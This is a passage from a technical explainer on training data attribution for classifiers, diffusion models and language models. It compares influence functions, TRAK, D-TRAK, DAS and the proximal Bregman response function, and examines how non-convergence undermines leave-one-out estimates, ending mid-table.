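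This makes the loss hard to predict by adding up scores. Suppose two groups of training examples each raise the log-odds by 2.31, whatever other data are present. Whichever group is added first cuts the loss by 0.60, and the other then cuts it by only 0.085. A score of 2.31 per group always gives the right change in log-odds, but no single score per group gives the right change in loss both when the group is added first and when it is added second.

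First-order estimates are even less accurate. With both groups present, the log-odds are 4.62 and the loss curve is almost flat. Using the slope at that point, we would estimate that removing both groups raises the loss by 0.045, but the actual rise is 0.68.

The gradients flatten in the same way. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L=-(1-p)\,\nabla f,$$

so the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model grows confident of the correct label. On a training example that the model fits with 99.9% probability, the factor $1-p$ is 0.001. On a mislabelled example whose recorded label gets a probability of 1%, it is 0.99, or 990 times as large.

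Influence estimates are proportional to the training example's gradient, so the gradient's factor $1-p$ scales the example's score for every test example. As a result, a few mislabelled or badly fitted examples can appear near the top or bottom of every ranking. This helps to find label errors but not to explain a particular prediction.

The test example also contributes a factor of $1-p$, but with one model and one test example it multiplies every score equally. Switching from the loss to the log-odds reverses the signs of the scores and changes their scale, but doesn't change their ranking by absolute value. The choice matters more when someone averages scores over several models or test examples, because the least confident predictions dominate an average of loss-based scores.

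Small scores for well-fitted training examples are often correct. In logistic regression, deleting an example that the model fits easily usually changes the parameters very little. But a neural network may predict an unusual example with high confidence only because it has memorised that example. The gradient of the loss on that example is then tiny after training, even though a network trained without the example might get it wrong.

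### Dividing by the size of the gradient

One remedy is to divide each training example's score by the size of its gradient, so that only the gradient's direction counts. The training points 2, 4 and 9 from the earlier sections have gradients of 6, 2 and −8, which become 1, 1 and −1 when divided by their sizes. The 9 no longer outweighs the others, but the 2 and the 4 now tie, although their leave-one-out values are 5.25 and 1.25. A model with many parameters would lose less information, since its gradients can point in many directions. Even so, the normalised scores no longer add up to an estimated change in loss.

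Normalising has not improved predictions of what happens on retraining. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried two versions, relative influence and renormalised influence, on a model that generates images. On CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they scored an LDS of 0.234 and 0.215, against 0.236 for TRAK without normalisation. Park and colleagues tested TracIn, which multiplies training and test gradients at several points during training, and found that replacing the plain product with a cosine similarity, which ignores size, made almost no difference.

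Someone who wants examples specific to one prediction may still prefer normalised scores, because they stop the same outliers from appearing in every list.

### TRAK: turning a network into a logistic regression

TRAK avoids part of the problem by working with log-odds. It has four main steps:

1. **Linearise the output.** Near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, replace the log-odds with the straight-line approximation $f(z;\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
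2. **Project the gradients.** A gradient has one entry per parameter, often millions. Multiplying it by a random matrix shortens it to a few thousand entries while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. Write $\phi$ for the shortened gradient on the test example and $\phi_i$ for the one on training example $i$.
3. **Solve the regression.** Statisticians have a formula for the approximate effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression. TRAK uses a simplified version, $\tau_i=\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened training gradients.
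4. **Average over models.** Repeat the calculation on models trained on different random subsets, which smooths out differences due to the random seed. TRAK averages the factors $1-p_i$ separately from the rest of the formula and then multiplies the two averages.

An optional last step sets small scores to zero. The method also works with more than two classes, because the relation between $L$ and $f$ still holds when $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

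TRAK still partly relies on the training loss. The product $\phi_i(1-p_i)$ is the projected gradient of that loss with its sign reversed, so badly fitted examples get extra weight. Using log-odds does change the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, because confidently fitted examples would contribute almost nothing to it if it were built from loss gradients.

Park and colleagues explain their choice to linearise the log-odds, but not the loss, as a compromise. Linearising more of the model leaves less for the regression step to approximate, but the loss curves too sharply as a function of the log-odds for a linear approximation to be accurate.

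They also removed or added parts of the formula and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2:

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| As used | 0.499 |
| Without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| With each example weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the matrix | 0.403 |
| Without the matrix | 0.056 |

The second row shows that the factor $1-p_i$ contains useful information, which may be why normalising helps so little. The third row is more surprising, because the textbook formula for logistic regression includes that weighting, yet it makes the predictions worse by reducing the influence of confidently fitted examples on the matrix.

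TRAK also scored far above ordinary influence functions, but this gap is weak evidence about log-odds because the influence functions in the comparison used only the network's last layer. On QNLI, a language task, TRAK's LDS fell from 0.589 to 0.195 when it also used only the last layer, close to the influence functions' score of about 0.19. Most of TRAK's lead on that task therefore came from using the whole network.

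According to Zheng and colleagues, the TRAK experiments made a more direct comparison, changing only the function, and found that gradients of the log-odds worked better than gradients of the loss, even for predicting the loss. For one test example, the loss falls whenever the log-odds rise, so the two rank any set of retrained models in exactly opposite orders. Averaging several runs per subset can change this slightly, but a good predictor of one will usually be a good predictor of the other.

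### Datamodels and the margin

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data and recorded each one's output on a test image. They then fitted a linear regression to predict that output from which training images were in the subset. Each training image's score is its coefficient in the regression, so the method doesn't need gradients, but it needs an output that a linear regression can fit.

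Correctness is a poor output to measure because more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by every model or incorrectly by every model, which leaves no variation to fit for those images. Ilyas and colleagues chose the correct-class margin instead. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. It has no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't flatten out as the loss does.

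With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds. With more than two, the log-odds compare the correct class with all the others combined. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the only two other classes have logits of 3 each, the margin is 2 but the log-odds are 1.31.

To choose among correctness, probability, loss and margin, the researchers trained 200 models on one fixed subset of the training data. They then checked whether each measure followed a normal distribution across the models for each test image, which is the ideal case for least-squares regression. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the measure was correctness, probability or loss, but the results for the margin were consistent with a normal distribution.

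Ilyas and colleagues call this check a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient. It examines the noise between runs on the same data, so it does not test whether the effects of different training images add up. The fitted regressions provide better evidence on that point, because they predicted the margins of models trained on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99.

The margin and the log-odds also have a drawback. Both count a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9% as much as one from 50% to 91%, even though only the second is likely to matter to someone using the classifier. A user who cares about the loss can add up the predicted changes in log-odds and then convert the total to a change in loss. In the example with two groups, this gives the correct rises in loss, 0.085 for removing one group and 0.68 for removing both.

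### Diffusion models: the wrong function predicts better

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have no correct label and so no log-odds. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image, and the network predicts that noise as $\epsilon_\theta$. The training loss is the squared distance between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over many draws of the noise and over timesteps, which set how much noise is added.

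Zheng and colleagues first applied TRAK with this loss as both the training objective and the output to predict. They then replaced the function whose gradients TRAK uses, but still tested how well the scores predicted the training loss of retrained models. One replacement was $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, the squared length of the predicted noise, which does not depend on the actual noise. On held-out CIFAR-2 images, it raised the LDS from 0.224 to 0.324. The average of the prediction's entries and two other measures of the prediction's size did almost as well, but its largest entry did no better than the loss.

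They named the method D-TRAK and used the squared length in their main experiments, which covered CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, CelebA faces, and two sets of ArtBench paintings. For the paintings, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion. D-TRAK beat TRAK on all five datasets, and it did better with gradients from 10 timesteps than TRAK did with 100.

The gradients suggest a reason. Leaving out the averages,

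$$\nabla L=2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2=2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta.$$

The gradients of the loss and of the prediction's squared length both contain $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the prediction responds to the parameters. The loss gradient multiplies it by the prediction error, which is small once the model fits well, much as $1-p$ is small for a confident classifier. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the gradient of the squared length therefore preserves more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$.

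Their next experiment fits this account. They multiplied $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$ by different mixtures of the predicted and the actual noise. The mixture that corresponds to the training loss, in which the two largely cancel, gave the worst LDS. The LDS rose towards both ends of the range, including the end where the multiplier is just the actual noise, which is random.

Part of D-TRAK's lead over TRAK depends on the researchers' choice to take gradients from the final model, which suited D-TRAK but not TRAK. On the smaller ArtBench set, TRAK nearly matched D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps, although finding that checkpoint takes many extra computations.

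A test that doesn't use the LDS also favoured D-TRAK. The researchers deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained the model and generated new pictures from the same random seeds as before. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity between old and new pictures was 0.881 after deletions chosen by D-TRAK and 0.943 after those chosen by TRAK. Deleting D-TRAK's choices also changed the pictures more on CelebA and ArtBench.

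### Measuring how far the output moves

*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation, that a change in loss is the wrong thing to measure. The loss measures how far each model's prediction is from the true noise. Two models' predictions can be equally far from it in different directions, so the difference in loss can be zero even though the models produce different images.

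Deleting the 9 in the three-point example moves the prediction but leaves the loss unchanged, so the 9 has zero value when measured by loss. Scoring points by the squared change in the prediction would instead give the 9 the highest score, 4, compared with 2.25 for the 2 and 0.25 for the 4.

On this view, D-TRAK works because the squared length of the predicted noise leaves out the true noise. But squared length also reduces a whole image to one number, so two different predictions of the same length get the same value. The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) instead estimates how deleting a training example would change the whole prediction, and takes the squared size of that change.

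The table gives the LDS of each method with gradients from 100 timesteps, first for held-out images and then for generated ones. In every case, the output to predict is the training loss.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.236 / 0.159 | 0.337 / 0.257 | 0.431 / 0.307 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.136 / 0.103 | 0.206 / 0.161 | 0.332 / 0.237 |
| ArtBench, 2 styles | 0.273 / 0.200 | 0.324 / 0.265 | 0.408 / 0.323 |
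| ArtBench, 5 styles | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.275 / 0.239 | 0.377 / 0.328 |

Lin and colleagues also directly tested their argument about the loss. They generated 60 images, deleted 1,000 random training images, retrained the model and generated the images again. The change in each generated image correlated more strongly with the change in predicted noise (0.485) than with the change in loss (0.257). With only 60 images and a correlation below 0.5, the test gives their argument modest support.

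DAS can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a training image helped or harmed. That may be fine for an artist who wants to know whether a painting affected a generated picture, but not for an engineer deciding which images to delete.

### Changing the test side or the training side

The influence formula uses a gradient on the training example and another on the test example. The derivation requires the first to be the gradient of the training loss, because deleting an example removes exactly that example's term from the loss. The test gradient can use any smooth function, since this choice only determines which output the scores describe. TRAK's use of log-odds is consistent with the derivation, but D-TRAK changes the function in both gradients and in the formula's matrix, so the derivation no longer supports its scores.

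*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports an experiment that changes only the function differentiated on the test side. The goal was to predict changes in the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives an image. Gradients of the training loss predicted these changes better than gradients of the ELBO itself, so the best function to differentiate may not be the one the user wants to predict.

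The paper also found that influence functions predict both rises and falls in the loss when training images are removed, whereas in practice the loss mostly rises. This may help explain why DAS predicts the loss so well without negative scores.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, changed both the test-side and training-side losses to ask a narrower question. Given a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu, for example, they look for the training images from which the model learned the character, not those from which it learned pencil drawing. Their test-side loss pushes the model in the same direction as adding "Pikachu" to the prompt would. Their training-side loss pushes it towards reproducing a particular training image.

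In one experiment, a model was trained on coloured shapes that included no red triangles, and was then used to generate red triangles. For each method, the ten highest-scoring training images were checked for whether they shared the generated image's shape and, separately, its colour. Concept-TRAK was right 80% of the time for shape and 90% for colour. D-TRAK and DAS were always right for shape but never for colour.

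The other methods could not have done well at both, because they produce one ranking per image and no training image was both red and a triangle. Their two percentages therefore can't add up to more than 100. The experiment shows that the question needs its own output function, but not that Concept-TRAK estimates influence more accurately. Park, Lai and colleagues say the comparison isn't a criticism of methods built for whole images.

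Another experiment added the changes one at a time. A model had learned a new prompt word from a few images, with everything else in the model frozen, and the task was to find those images among 100,000 others.

| Version | Share of the right images in the top ten |
|---|---|
| TRAK with the training loss | 0.04 |
| New loss on the test side | 0.261 |
| New loss on the training side as well | 0.335 |
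| Random noise replaced by a fixed calculation | 0.564 |
| Gradients normalised at each timestep | 0.955 |

The largest gain came from normalising, which did little to improve the LDS in the earlier comparison. There, normalising removed differences in size between training examples, which can reflect real differences in influence. Here, it stops a few timesteps with large gradients from outweighing the rest. Lin and colleagues also found that normalising across timesteps improved both DAS and D-TRAK.

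### How to choose, and what the scores then mean

The choice of which output to predict should depend on the purpose. The log-odds and the margin are sensible defaults for explaining a classifier's decision. If the loss itself matters, it can remain the target even when the calculation uses log-odds. For a generated image, the user has to decide whether they want to know how well the model fits the image, how much the image would change, or where one element of it came from.

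Comparing functions to differentiate makes sense only after the output to predict has been chosen. The comparison checks how well each function's scores predict that output in retrained models. The output must stay the same throughout, because otherwise a higher LDS may only mean that the new output is easier to predict. It is also best to pick the function using one set of retrained models and report its LDS on another.

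One objection to choosing the function with the highest LDS is that the resulting score has no clear meaning. Unlike a leave-one-out value, which is a change in loss, a D-TRAK score doesn't estimate a change in any particular quantity. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't satisfactorily explain why D-TRAK beats TRAK or say whether a better function exists. Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect the same function to work best on a different kind of model.

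D-TRAK can be defended as useful even without a derivation, because its scores predict the training loss of retrained models better than TRAK's do, and deleting the images it selects changes the output more. If the loss is the right quantity to predict, these results are evidence against the usual approximation, not against loss-based values.

The tests support using D-TRAK to pick out influential groups of training images, but only for models and datasets like those in the experiments. They don't support paying artists in proportion to their D-TRAK scores, because the LDS measures only rank order.

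## Using influence functions on a model that has not converged

Influence functions are derived for a model trained to a unique minimum, but neural network training rarely ends at one. People stop early to save compute, or because the validation loss has started to rise. The formula still gives a number for every training example, but we can no longer tell from the derivation what that number estimates.

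### What fails when training stops early

The earlier run on the points 2, 4 and 9 is an example of training that stops before the gradient reaches zero. The prediction started at 0 and stopped at 3.5, which is 70% of the way to the mean of 5. Retraining without one point, with the same learning rate and number of steps, moves the prediction 70% of the way from 0 to the mean of the other two. The validation target is still 4.

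| Point removed | Prediction after retraining | Leave-one-out value | Influence estimate at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.55 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.85 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 3.36 | 1.83 |

The estimates have the wrong sign for both the 2 and the 4. For the 2, the formula correctly predicts that the model's output will rise, but not that it will pass the target. For the 4, the formula gets the direction wrong. It compares each point with the current prediction, and since 4 is above 3.5, it implies that removing the 4 will lower the prediction. The effect of retraining depends instead on how the 4 compares with the mean of the other two points. That mean is 5.5, so removing the 4 raises the prediction. At the minimum, the prediction is the mean of all the points, so the two comparisons always agree on the direction.

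Large networks usually have no unique optimum, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. Moving between these settings leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero and the Hessian has no inverse.

In other directions the loss may curve downward. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, so downward curvature gives it negative eigenvalues. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier. Damping adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but the regularisation in that experiment was about 0.0001, too small to make that eigenvalue positive.

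### A quadratic example

The size of the error depends on the curvature. Take one direction in which the training loss has constant curvature $h$, and run gradient descent with learning rate $r$. Giving a training example a small extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon g$ to the gradient at every step, where $g$ is the example's gradient in that direction, treated here as constant. Let $d_t$ be the resulting shift in the parameter after $t$ steps, per unit of $\epsilon$. It starts at zero. Each step multiplies the existing shift by $1-rh$ and adds $-rg$, so

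$$d_{t+1}=(1-rh)\,d_t-rg,\qquad d_T=-g\,\frac{1-(1-rh)^T}{h}.$$

The influence function gives $-g/h$, which $d_T$ approaches as the number of steps grows if $rh$ is between 0 and 2. The table shows both quantities as multiples of $-g$, for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps.

| Curvature $h$ | Actual effect after 100 steps | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 |
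| 0 | 10 | undefined |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 |

The influence function and the actual effect agree in the steep direction. In the nearly flat direction, the influence function gives a shift that would take about 4,600 steps to be 99% complete. As the curvature passes through zero, the actual effect barely changes, but the influence function grows without limit and then changes sign.

Ignoring the flat directions would avoid these errors but lose too much information. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that restricting influence functions to high-curvature directions clearly lowered their LDS.

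### The early failures and the dispute over their cause

Koh and Liang reported one success on a neural network with a non-convex loss, a small image classifier with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that result generalized. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, deleted one example at a time, and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters.

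With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, and even with damping the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Basu and colleagues attributed this partly to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes a linear approximation less accurate.

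In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer, which is normally a convex problem when the other layers are frozen, so their test could have missed a real effect of depth. They too found that accuracy fell sharply on larger networks and image datasets.

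Epifano and colleagues also criticised how researchers had been checking the estimates. In one comparison, two sets of estimates both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the actual effects, although only one set matched them well apart from scale. When they continued training a digit classifier after deleting an example, the test loss fluctuated, which suggested that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the supposed true effect would partly reflect a move to a different solution. They concluded that the checks were flawed, but could not say exactly where or why the checks fail.

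### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the causes separately. They started from leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the number that influence software computes. This gave the five differences named earlier:

1. **The warm-start gap.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from the original initialisation, while the influence function describes a small move from the trained parameters. With several minima, the two can lead to different places.
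2. **The proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that has to stay nearby.
3. **The non-convergence gap.** If the model had not finished training, continuing without an example also gives it more time to fit all the others. In the three-point example, continuing from 3.5 without the 2 moves the prediction to 6.5, a rise of 3. But half of that rise would have happened anyway, since continuing with all three points moves it to 5.
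4. **The linearisation error.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. **The solver error.** Software can't invert a large Hessian exactly, so it approximates the result iteratively.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between questions. Only the last two are errors in answering one.

They measured each difference by how much it changed the model's outputs on the training data, using networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The three gaps dominated in every case, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a small language model trained for only 10 epochs, non-convergence contributed most.

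Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five differences. Depth was not strongly related to these differences, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error, so good results for single examples do not carry over to large groups.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then defined the question that the formula does answer. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

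$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the model as training left it, $z$ is the example to remove and $\lambda$ is the damping. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which cancels that example's contribution to training. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model outputs $y$, and $\hat y_i$ is the trained model's output, then

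$$D_i=\ell_i(y_i)-\ell_i(\hat y_i)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat y_i)^\top(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

For squared error, the Bregman divergence in the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the squared distance between the new output and the old one. For both squared error and cross-entropy, using this divergence amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the real labels. The existing model fits those predictions perfectly, so it counts as fully trained no matter how early training stopped. If the ordinary damped influence function uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that never has negative eigenvalues, it is exactly the first-order approximation to the PBRF.

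In the three-point example without damping, the PBRF moves the prediction from 3.5 to 4.25, 3.25 or 0.75 when the 2, the 4 or the 9 is removed, respectively. The resulting values are −0.19, 0.31 and 10.31. Unlike the values from retraining, these have the same signs and order as the influence estimates, but their sizes differ greatly from the estimates because each point is a third of the data.

For logistic regression, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.999 between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining. For a neural network with two hidden layers, the correlation was 0.03 with retraining but 0.97 with the PBRF. They then tested five networks on handwritten digits:

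| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiment used only 20 deleted examples per network, so the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise. Rank correlations with the PBRF were also lower for some networks, falling to 0.52 for LeNet. Even so, the difference between the last column and the other two is too large to be noise.

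### Does the new target rescue the method?

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions seem fragile only when judged against leave-one-out retraining, and that they accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They add that people mostly use the scores to find influential or mislabelled examples, which does not require exact leave-one-out effects. They also consider the PBRF better than retraining in one respect, because retraining a partly trained model mixes the effect of an example with the effect of more training.

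That last argument is a good reason to remove the non-convergence gap, but not the other two gaps. Someone who deletes an example and retrains from scratch will get a model from a different minimum, and nothing will hold it near the old one. One can also remove the non-convergence gap without changing the loss, by continuing training with and without the example and comparing the results.

Influence functions match the PBRF closely in part because of how Bae and colleagues defined it. They adopted the formula's assumptions one by one, until only linearisation and solver error separated the two. Their experiments show that these errors are small for single deletions, which was not guaranteed, but cannot show that the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

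Later papers interpret the result differently. *Steering by Influence* (2026) accepts the new target and treats the damped score as an exact influence on a different object. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should define the target separately from the method that estimates it. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) states that there is "no universal consensus" on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

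Another defence of influence functions keeps their original target. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove that the loss need not be convex if training runs for long enough. Under certain conditions, including a shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight approaches the influence function, plus a component in the flat directions. In a regression on concrete strength, predictions from the derivative and from the influence function reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. If training ends instead at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, they expect the derivative to grow without limit.

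Training for longer may not help, though. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that influence scores shrink as a model fits its data more closely. At a perfect fit they predict no change, even though changing a training label would still change the model.

Influence scores can also be useful when they don't match the results of any retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm which sentences had taught it. They then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. This supports using the scores to find examples worth reading, but not to measure how much each example contributed.

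Under the new target, the influence function is therefore still useful as a measure of how a given model responds to a small nearby change. The scores are still not leave-one-out values, so the new target does not help a user who needs those, for example to decide what to delete before retraining.

### How long the predictions last

Schioppa and colleagues tested influence predictions over time by continuing to train a model on a slightly reweighted loss. They first proved that a local version of the formula does not require convexity. If the Hessian is invertible, there is exactly one nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. The influence function gives the first-order move to that point, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

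They also found that TracIn, because it only adds up gradient products, ignores how a change at one step alters every later step. In the quadratic example, adding up the gradients gives $rT$, or 10, at every curvature. That is close to the true 9.5 in the nearly flat direction but ten times too large in the steep one. The influence function instead fails in the nearly flat direction.

The more serious limit is that two training runs can drift apart. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between the original and reweighted runs is at most

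$$C\epsilon S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),$$

where $C$ and $A$ are constants that limit how sharply the loss and its gradient can change. This is only an upper bound, but in experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, the distance did grow exponentially. The quadratic example shows how this can happen. At a curvature of −0.01, the effect of the extra weight is 10.5 after 100 steps, 172 after 1,000 and about 14,700 after 5,000. A first-order estimate assumes a small change, so it eventually fails.

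Schioppa and colleagues tested how soon the predictions of influence functions fail as training continues. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time, kept the order of the batches the same, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after each step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. It also faded for T5 and a vision transformer. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to judge influence functions by retraining from scratch, because these functions can only predict the effects of a limited amount of further training.

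One criticism of Bae and colleagues is that they rely on convexity. This seems too strong, because the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) requires the loss to be convex only in the model's outputs, and damping then makes its objective curve upward in every direction at the trained parameters. A better objection is that influence estimates become less predictive as training continues, because the behaviour of a model kept close to its starting point is weak evidence of where unrestricted training will take it.

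Recent evidence from language models also suggests that influence estimates are accurate only over short stretches of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do arithmetic and differentiated through the recorded training steps, which does not require assuming convergence. Over four windows of 100 steps, the typical LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On a smaller model, it fell to −0.08 when the window grew to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed. Over the whole run, it was about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from chance. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS near zero even for the short windows.

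Influence functions can help correct some mistakes even if their predictions hold for only a few training steps. For each test example that a model had misclassified, Schioppa and colleagues relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported the mistake, then trained for at most 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random training examples with the same label. For ResNet, where the influence predictions had been worse, the success rate rose by only 2%.

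### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to its training algorithm or earlier checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such a person can't find out how much a training example contributed to the model, because that would require going back to the original training. They propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead, with further training as the standard for judging such measurements.

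Their procedure starts two runs from the final model, one on all the training data and one without example $i$. It subtracts the output of the first run from that of the second, which removes the effect of further training alone. Since training is random, it then averages over many runs:

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta_{-i})-g(\theta_{\text{all}})\big],$$

where $g$ is the output function and $\theta_{-i}$ and $\theta_{\text{all}}$ are the parameters after further training without the example and with all the data. Unlike the PBRF, this uses the ordinary training loss.

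Wei and colleagues also derive an influence formula for models that have not converged. It replaces the example's gradient with

$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated move that the parameters would make if training continued on all the data. In the three-point example, $\Delta$ is 1.5, and the gradient on the 2 changes from 3 to 6, which is what it would be at the minimum. The estimated shift from deleting the 2 then rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as for a converged model. Wei and colleagues left this correction out of their main experiments, to stay consistent with existing methods.

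The experiments used four tabular datasets, one dataset of small photographs and one of film reviews. For each dataset, the researchers left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. They used cosine similarity to compare these results with the estimates.

First-order methods, which multiply gradients without using the Hessian, were among the most accurate at first but got worse with further training. Most influence methods were more stable, and some improved with more steps, but they never matched the first-order methods' best accuracy. All the methods did much worse on the photographs and reviews than on the tables. TRAK, restricted to a single model, gave poor approximations.

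The quadratic example suggests why the two kinds of method behave differently. After one step, a training example's effect is proportional to its gradient, regardless of curvature, so multiplying gradients works well. Curvature matters more with each further step, and the influence function becomes accurate only once training has converged even along the flat directions.

Wei and colleagues also compared the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch on two of the tables. They found almost no correlation, which agrees with Bae and colleagues' results for neural networks. A good match with further training is therefore no evidence about what would have happened if the model had never trained on the example.

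Further training did help find mislabelled examples. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels and measured how often a flipped example ranked as more suspicious than an unflipped one, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 99.5% on the film reviews, 76% on a table of credit records and 63% on census data. These figures are for further training itself, not for the estimates that need less computation.

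The procedure takes a lot of compute. Further training on the film reviews took about 1,000 GPU-hours for 50 training examples, though 10 or 20 seeds would have given most of the benefit of 100. Wei and colleagues also leave open how long the further training should be. If it is too short, the effect may be too small to measure, and if it is too long, the result no longer describes the original model.

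### Checks to run on a checkpoint

One way to check convergence without deleting any examples is to continue training on all the data for a short time and record how much the output of interest changes. If it changes by much more than the predicted effect of deleting an example, the model has not converged enough for this purpose. A small gradient is weaker evidence of convergence, because the gradient can be tiny in a flat direction while the parameters still have far to go.

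The next check is to estimate the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which software can do without storing the whole matrix. If it is negative and its magnitude exceeds the damping, conjugate gradient, a common solver, is unsafe. Schioppa and colleagues found that conjugate gradient gave estimates with no predictive power, while a related solver, conjugate residual, worked because it does not require positive eigenvalues. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix also avoids the problem, but it changes the quantity being estimated.

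Recomputing the scores at a slightly later checkpoint is also a useful check. If many of them change sign, as the score of the 2 did in the three-point example, they depend on the checkpoint and are not a stable property of the data.

The remaining checks require deleting examples one at a time, from a sample that should include high, middling and low scores. Minimising the PBRF objective for each deletion tests the solver and the linear approximation. Continuing training with and without each example, over several seeds, tests whether the scores predict the effect of deletion in real training, and for how many steps. Only retraining from scratch tests whether the scores are leave-one-out values.

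| Result | What a high score may be said to mean |
|---|---|
| Scores match retraining from scratch | Without this example, training would have produced a model with a higher loss on this prediction |
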